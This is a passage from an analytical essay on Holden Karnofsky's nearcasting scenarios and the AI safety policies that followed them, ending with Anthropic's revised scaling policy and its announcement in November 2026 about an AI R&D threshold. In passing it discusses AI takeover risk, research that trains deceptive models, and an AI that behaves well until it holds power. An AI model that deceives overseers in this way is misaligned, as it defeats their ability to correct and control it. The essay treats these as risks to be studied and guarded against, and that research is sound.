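Even if Magma's AI is safer than the rival's, releasing it can increase the total risk because the rival's AI may still cause a catastrophe. In the earlier example, the chance of catastrophe is 20% from Magma's AI and 40% from the rival's. If Magma releases its AI and fails to stop the rival, the total risk rises from 40% to 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 52%. For the release to reduce the risk, Magma's AI must have more than a 37.5% chance of stopping the rival, assuming it doesn't cause a catastrophe itself. If Magma has slightly underestimated its AI's risk and the true figure is 30%, the required chance is about 64%.

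The rival may not wait for Magma to decide. One analyst has reversed Karnofsky's question to pose the "rival AI deployment problem", in which a state has convincing evidence that a rival will probably be able to deploy advanced AI within two years and must decide what to do.

The state could accept this, as the United States accepted the Soviet atomic bomb, but major powers often fight when they feel threatened. The political scientist Graham Allison found that 12 of 16 historical challenges to a leading power ended in war. The state could instead use sanctions, sabotage or military strikes, but these might escalate and might only cause a delay. Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, delayed the Iranian program without ending it.

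The analyst thinks the least bad choice may be for the two states to agree not to deploy AI until they can prove it is aligned, and to settle in advance what to use it for. Cancer research should be easy to agree on, but physics research that might lead to new weapons would be harder. To check that the other side was complying, each could inspect data centers, track chips and AI experts, or install locks that let computers run only with both sides' permission. The analyst doesn't know whether this would be enough for either side to trust the other.

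This is a serious difficulty for Karnofsky's plan, because the 6 to 24 months Magma needs for safety work also give a rival state time to sabotage it. Good intentions may not help much either, because even using AI to prevent global catastrophes could involve surveillance and interference with other countries' weapons, and those countries would probably object.

### When misaligned AI is no longer the main danger

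In the third phase, misaligned AI is a low risk everywhere, and the main danger is what people do with AI that obeys them. Some people and governments may try to seize power and lock in a bad world. If several powers have a credible chance of permanently dominating the world, Karnofsky suggests that Magma might help a "beneficial coalition" win, and lobby that coalition to govern well. IAIA might try to broker a peaceful compromise, perhaps with different powers governing different parts of the world.

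If the world still has many governments that mostly respect one another's borders, Karnofsky would rather see AI developers work on technology that makes people more capable and more inclined to care about the common good.

Karnofsky says he wants by default to leave the world's governments as they are, partly so that many different parties could accept his plan. Helping one coalition dominate the world is hard to reconcile with that aim. It also relies heavily on the assumption that Magma is good, since a private company would be choosing who rules.

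### Succeeding without doing well

Karnofsky wrote two success stories, one with a fairly gradual takeoff and the other with a more sudden one. Both depend on a leading AI company, which he calls Magma, and a standards-and-monitoring organization repeatedly making good decisions. He thought things would look much better if Magma's systems passed the key safety tests on the first try. In *Success without dignity*, he asked what would happen if people handled things badly.

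The title is a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works. Yudkowsky had written in 2022 that humanity would not solve alignment. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, he expected Facebook's AI researchers to destroy the world about a year later. He suggested that people aim to die with dignity, which he measured in the log odds of survival, with one point for each doubling of the odds. Doubling the odds raises a one-in-a-million chance of survival to about two in a million, but it raises a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) to about 18% (2 to 9). An effort that doubles the odds therefore adds far more to the chance of survival if Karnofsky is right about the starting odds.

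Karnofsky gave humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. In this scenario, people do as little to prepare as they do in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, but they get lucky. Aligning AI of roughly human ability might turn out to be easy. Models learn many human concepts from text, so a little further training may be enough to make them do what their supervisors hope for.

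Safe AI could then greatly outnumber misaligned AI and do an enormous amount of research. That research might produce a cheap alignment method that still works on far more capable systems, or strong enough evidence of danger to persuade governments to monitor AI projects. It might also make computer security good enough to contain extremely capable AI. Safety research wouldn't have to keep pace with everything else for long, because one decisive result might be enough.

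A very fast takeoff would leave no time for this. Karnofsky accepts that there might be only months between human-level AI and something far more capable, but a huge number of AI researchers could do a lot in a few months. The growth might also come from more copies of AI rather than smarter AI. That would be easier to handle, although he thinks growth from smarter AI is more likely. He sees little sign in history of attack outpacing defense. Capable people who want to cause mass destruction appear from time to time, and so far they haven't managed anything on this scale.

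He thinks each of these objections is less than 50% likely to be right, and says the same of Soares's argument that even human-level ability tends to bring dangerous aims. These estimates are compatible with a lot of pessimism. If the three objections were independent and each was just under 50% likely, the chance that all three are wrong would be just over 0.5³ = 12.5%, only a little more than the 10% he claims. One reader agreed that luck could be enough, but thought that the history of new technology supports at least moderate pessimism. For example, the people who introduced social media showed little foresight about its effects on society.

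By July 2025 Karnofsky was more hopeful. The summary of 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* puts his odds of things going well at roughly 50/50 even if humanity stays reckless. In the conversation, he says there will "probably" be a happy ending, though he rates humanity's handling of AI close to 0 out of 10. One reason for his hope was that researchers had already had two and a half years to study AI smart enough to be informative but not smart enough to take over.

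Karnofsky's other reason is that the side with most of the resources usually wins. For example, criminals ignore rules that bind the police, but most places still have the rule of law. Wiblin, who interviewed him, replied that biological weapons might be an exception, and that a company might pull ahead because it is reckless. Karnofsky conceded that there would be a problem if the less responsible companies were not behind.

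### Do the others want to slow down?

In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky described two companies that would both "love to move slowly and be careful" but race because each fears the other would be more reckless. This is roughly a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off slowing down but neither dares to do it alone. A merger or a reliable agreement would solve the problem.

In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he rejected this as a description of the actual race, saying it "explains almost nothing about the challenge of the AI risk problem". He compared the situation to fighting off tigers in the wilderness, which isn't defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. In his view, too many developers don't believe in the risk, or don't care about it, and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. He thinks progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries stayed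 away from AI companies.

This was less of a reversal than it sounds, since he had already written in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* that most people pushing AI forward don't believe in the danger, and his minefield analogy had always included incautious developers. But the argument is convenient for someone who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and he says he isn't exactly a neutral party. Wiblin suggested that other companies' leaders may be more worried in private than in public. Karnofsky replied that he would be embarrassed if that turned out to be true.

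If he is right about the other developers, a cautious company can't stop the race by leaving it, though that doesn't show that staying does more good than harm. Deals between companies would also, in that case, achieve less than the minefield essay suggests. A company that races out of fear may stop if someone removes the reason for the fear, but one that wants to race has to be persuaded that the danger is real or face a penalty large enough to matter. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Anthropic has called for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. Karnofsky would presumably welcome that, but on his account many of Anthropic's competitors wouldn't use the option.

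### What exists in place of IAIA

In late 2026 no agency has IAIA's reach, but some American states have begun to require parts of what it would do. The Paypers (2026) describes the main rules in *New York RAISE Act*. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and allows 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois has a similar law. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. A draft federal bill, which Transformer calls the best AI safety bill yet, would add transparency rules and outside audits nationwide and provide $100 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

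These laws do more to inform governments and the public than to contain developers. New York's law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Karnofsky's IAIA was supposed to be able to get a dangerous project shut down in any country.

The United States and China have meanwhile been arguing about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one and does not require stealing its weights. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quotes an American official as saying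 that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

If the official is right, defensive deployment has a drawback that better protection of weights won't remove. Karnofsky wanted cautious developers to deploy safe AI widely so they could stay ahead, but competitors can train on every answer those systems give. Magma could limit access to its best systems, but it would give up some of the money and influence that were supposed to keep it ahead.

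## What did he want done in advance, and how far did the ideas travel?

Karnofsky concluded that preparation should start early, even if the most useful safety research becomes possible only when transformative AI is a year or two away, because Magma will need some things that it can't produce in a year. He thought that building systems secure enough for very high-stakes AI could easily take years, and extra AI labor can't always shorten such work. Institutions also need practice, since a board that has never turned down a profitable release is unlikely to handle its first refusal well when a rival is six months behind.

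### Could it wait for better help?

Some AI strategy researchers have since argued for postponing much of the thinking. They say there are more open questions than people to work on them, and that at some point AI will multiply the world's capacity for strategy research a hundredfold. They guess this is about five years off, though it could be anywhere from 18 months to 15 years. Work done now on a question that matters only after that point will probably add very little. They would therefore put off most work on aligning superintelligent AI, dividing up outer space or making deals with AI systems, and concentrate on decisions that people must make before then.

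A critic accepted the logic but thought it much less decisive. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will do more than a hundred times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that it will do almost none, perhaps because it is better at engineering than at philosophy. Work done today then keeps about half its value (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.5). Some topics are more than twice as valuable as others, so halving a topic's value isn't enough to rule it out. If the chance that AI will help is 90%, the work keeps about a tenth of its value, and the critic doubted that anyone could often be more confident than that.

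The critic also asked how to divide people between topics if the value of one more researcher is inversely proportional to the work already done. Suppose there are 110 researchers and two equally important topics, one that will certainly get no help from AI and one with a 90% chance of getting help. Then 100 people should work on the first and 10 on the second. The researchers who proposed waiting agreed with the mathematics, but thought confidence above 90% would often be reasonable.

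Another reader raised a point that matters more for Karnofsky, which is that strategy research is nearly all thinking, whereas other kinds of preparation involve delays that thinking can't remove. A huge AI workforce could quickly work out how a company should be governed, but it couldn't give the company five years' experience of being run that way. The case for waiting is therefore a reasonable objection to some of Karnofsky's essays, especially where he considers who should govern the world once AI is safe, but a much weaker objection to his advice to companies.

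### Advice to AI companies

Karnofsky gave that advice in February 2023, in *What AI companies can do today to help*. He disclosed in a footnote that his wife worked at Anthropic, had worked at OpenAI, and held equity in both. He said he could name more than one company that had made a serious effort at each of his suggestions, but chose not to.

Karnofsky started with alignment research, security and standards. He wanted AI companies to encourage their best researchers who were flexible about what they worked on to work on safety, and to find ways to work with outside researchers. He also wanted them to hire some security staff to experiment with unusual arrangements that may become necessary when AI is more worth stealing. Their standards should say what a dangerous system would be able to do, and what the company will do if it sees a system do it.

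He also wanted companies to avoid hype, and generally thought that the fewer flashy demonstrations and breakthrough papers they put out, the better. He thought transformative AI could plausibly arrive within ten years, and that the work that might make it safe had barely begun. Some people told him that hype at least helps the public see what is coming, but he feared that people would mostly learn that AI is powerful and that people like them should be the ones to build it.

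Much of the essay is about making it possible for a company to choose to give up profit. Shareholders could sue an ordinary corporation for holding back a profitable but dangerous system, so he favored public benefit corporations, which can legally weigh other interests, or companies controlled by a nonprofit. He wanted leaders to discuss in advance when they would stop training more powerful models, whom they would tell if they thought a model was dangerous, and what they would do with AI that could do most human work. He suggested they practice on smaller questions that come up regularly, such as whether to publish a research result.

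Karnofsky also advised companies to choose their staff and investors carefully and warn them early, because he wouldn't want to run a company in this situation with lots of angry people asking about the value of their shares. He thought companies should say, publicly or internally, how they would handle hard cases, but that these commitments should mostly be non-binding because nobody can predict the future in enough detail. He hoped that even a non-binding promise would make a company more likely to do the right thing when it conflicted with profit. Companies have to do this while still raising money and building leading systems, which he called walking a tightrope.

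Karnofsky was less enthusiastic about some things that companies present as public benefits. He didn't think stopping models from producing pornography or toxic language did much about the risks that worried him. He considered releasing models openly negative or at best neutral, because it adds to the hype and makes standards harder to enforce. In the version on his blog, Cold Takes, he says only that he doesn't tend to think it highly beneficial for those risks. He also thought companies generally shouldn't try to draw more government attention to AI, though forming relationships with policymakers could be good.

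The last point surprised a reader, Sam Ward. He argued that governments have at least some incentive to consider the public good, while companies have a long record of ignoring the harm they do to others, from the East India Company in Bengal to tobacco and fossil fuels. He thought better internal governance might help at some companies, but didn't expect it to be reliable or to spread to most. Karnofsky saw some truth in this, but replied that involving governments too early also has big downsides.

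Later events have supported Ward's objection more than the reply. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said he saw no way to make the risk low without government policy playing an important role. Anthropic's chief executive now campaigns for legislation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for it. Karnofsky might still say that 2023 was too early, but if powerful AI was at least 10% likely within ten years, it is hard to see how governments could have waited much longer.

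On governance, Anthropic looks a lot like the company Karnofsky described, but it can't have got the idea from his essay, because it was already a public benefit corporation when he wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, a trust whose members have no financial stake will elect most of the directors, and a company organized by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. These arrangements matter because a company can't choose its investors carefully once anyone can buy its shares. Karnofsky worried in 2023 about too much money pouring into AI too fast, and at the proposed price Anthropic would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees.

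### What reached funders and researchers

One of Karnofsky's stated aims for nearcasting was to guide grants, and two Open Philanthropy colleagues, Cotra and Luke Muehlhauser, took part in the work. Karnofsky helped run the organization, so the essays probably affected what it funded, but no known grant announcement or request for proposals cites the series.

Karnofsky had also circulated a list of research questions in early 2022, a few months before he introduced nearcasting. One was how an AI company or government should handle various situations in which it was close to transformative AI, and what that implied it should do now. He suggested judging how hard alignment is by writing down exactly what one would do if it suddenly became clear that someone could build such AI within months using existing techniques. His essay on how Magma might align its AI is more or less this exercise.

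The clearest evidence that Karnofsky influenced a researcher comes from Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organization Redwood Research. In a talk in early 2023, Shlegeris said he was borrowing heavily from Karnofsky's deployment analysis, and he used Magma to decide which alignment research to do. He assumed the company would handle the problem sensibly and asked which research would improve its plan. Some techniques, such as training one AI to point out flaws in another's work, are ready to use. Some theoretical work would help if it succeeded, whatever AI turns out to be like. A third kind of research deliberately produces models that misbehave in the ways people fear, so that researchers can test remedies on something close to the real problem.

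Shlegeris guessed that this had made his research the year before perhaps twice as good as it would have been if he had stopped thinking about the future after one sentence, and he didn't claim that was a big difference. He was also uneasy about assuming that the company would be sensible, since an AI takeover might happen because nobody bothered to use the available methods. When he published the talk, he regretted its relaxed tone. He thought companies following such a plan within ten years would still run a 10–20% risk of an AI takeover, and called that totally unacceptable.

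The supply of useful work has also changed. In his 2022 list, Karnofsky said that a "vanishingly small" share of alignment research both addressed the hardest parts of the problem and was easy for newcomers to join. In the interview with 80,000 Hours three years later, he listed 39 projects that excited him, most with measurable results. Researchers can train deceptive models and test ways to catch them, or work on stopping insiders from planting secret loyalties in a model during training. They can also train AI to do alignment research, which would provide the larger workforce that the case for waiting relies on sooner. The King Lear problem remains because a method that catches models trained to deceive may not catch an AI that does nothing wrong until it has power.

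### If-then commitments and Anthropic's policy

Karnofsky had more visible influence on company policy. In 2023 he worked with METR to develop and promote responsible scaling policies, in which a company says that if its AI reaches some dangerous capability, then certain protections must be in place. He later wrote a report on these "if-then commitments". Nothing shows that the idea came from nearcasting. The standards he recommended to companies in February 2023 have the same if-then form, but so do many safety rules.

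Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. By early 2026, 11 other companies had similar policies, Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had built on them. Karnofsky began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after it came out, and joined full-time in January 2025 with the policy as his main job.

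In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he gives three reasons for working at a leading AI company. Such a company can develop cheap safety measures that rivals may copy, put pressure on rivals by recruiting people who care about responsibility, and tell the world how powerful models behave. A few years earlier, he hadn't been sure that a company could compete at the frontier and still put safety first. He thinks Anthropic does both, though he says this may not last. He also admits that his case is unusual, because a nonprofit's main advantage is its neutrality and nobody would see him as neutral wherever he worked.

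Anthropic's original policy appeared to commit the company to pausing if it couldn't put the required protections in place. On February 24, 2026, it replaced this policy with a version whose development Karnofsky had led. The company now lists a few things it will do regardless of what its competitors do, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It presents the more demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry. It also publishes regular risk reports and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it calls ambitious but says are not hard commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports one executive's explanation that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

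In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explains the change by saying that the old policy worked when its goals were hard but achievable. It got many departments to cooperate on making Anthropic's models resist attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons, which he doubts would have happened otherwise. But the next level seemed to require protection against theft by states, and he saw no way to achieve that in time except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much. As he had argued in 2023, security takes years to build, but starting that year wasn't early enough.

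The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit danger. If it said that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to slow down or stop, so Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that none had. He doesn't think the company made an unreasonable call. A pause might also have failed to persuade anyone else, because a company can go for a long time without being able to show either that its AI is safe or that it is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of misuse was low. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

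This is also a problem for the Magma scenario, in which Karnofsky hoped Magma could use evidence of danger to warn governments and careful competitors. If the evidence stays ambiguous until very late, Magma has to decide whether to delay while it still can't convince anyone else that a delay is necessary.

Critics mainly objected that Anthropic had broken its word. One, responding to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, recalled that almost every time the subject came up, employees told him the policy was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Karnofsky wasn't at the company when it made the commitments. Karnofsky blames Anthropic for giving the impression that it had bound itself, and points out that the policy had always let it loosen its rules if competitors didn't follow similar ones.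 His position is close to the one he took in February 2023, when he already wanted most commitments to be non-binding. But in the Cold Takes version of that essay, he also imagined companies committing not to deploy any system they couldn't convincingly show to be safe. He now doesn't believe any leading company would slow down much on its own because of such a policy.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it was better than leaving in place a promise Anthropic wouldn't fulfill. They still worry that other companies will drop their promises without publishing anything in return. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

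### The threshold of November 2026

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. When Karnofsky defended the new policy in February, he said the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the old policy's highest threshold of this kind within two years. Less than nine months later, on November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the current one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the announcement through three versions of the company's prospectus. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had happened before and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.

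The threshold can be met in either of two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, and the company says its newest model doesn't seem close. The other is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with a substantial part of it plausibly due to AI's own contribution. Anthropic can count an expected doubling as well as an observed one, and it based its decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress.

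A binding rule would have been hard to apply here. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but finds it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied progress at 1.97 times the baseline rate, and that most of the researchers involved still leaned towards thinking the company hadn't crossed the threshold. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so a company required to stop at 2 would have had a strong incentive to choose the lower figure.

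If the old policy had still applied, Anthropic would probably have had to pause, use its exemption or argue that it hadn't reached the threshold. Under the new policy, it made the announcement and carried on. This supports Karnofsky's claim that a company will be more honest about danger when honesty has milder consequences for it. But the announcement gave outsiders little they could check. Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had redacted forecasts of this kind from METR's assessment.

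Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and its implications, and promised further reports. Its current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), doesn't require a pause at this point. Instead, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behavior by its staff and its AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of alignment. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it had already met one related goal almost three months early by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, with the aim of matching or beating all the outsiders it pays to look for them.

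That is some evidence that a non-binding goal can get work done. Karnofsky's advice in 2023 rested on a stronger claim, that a non-binding promise would make a company more likely to do the right thing when doing so hurt its profits. The November announcement doesn't test this, because nine months earlier Anthropic had removed the promise that would have hurt its profits most.
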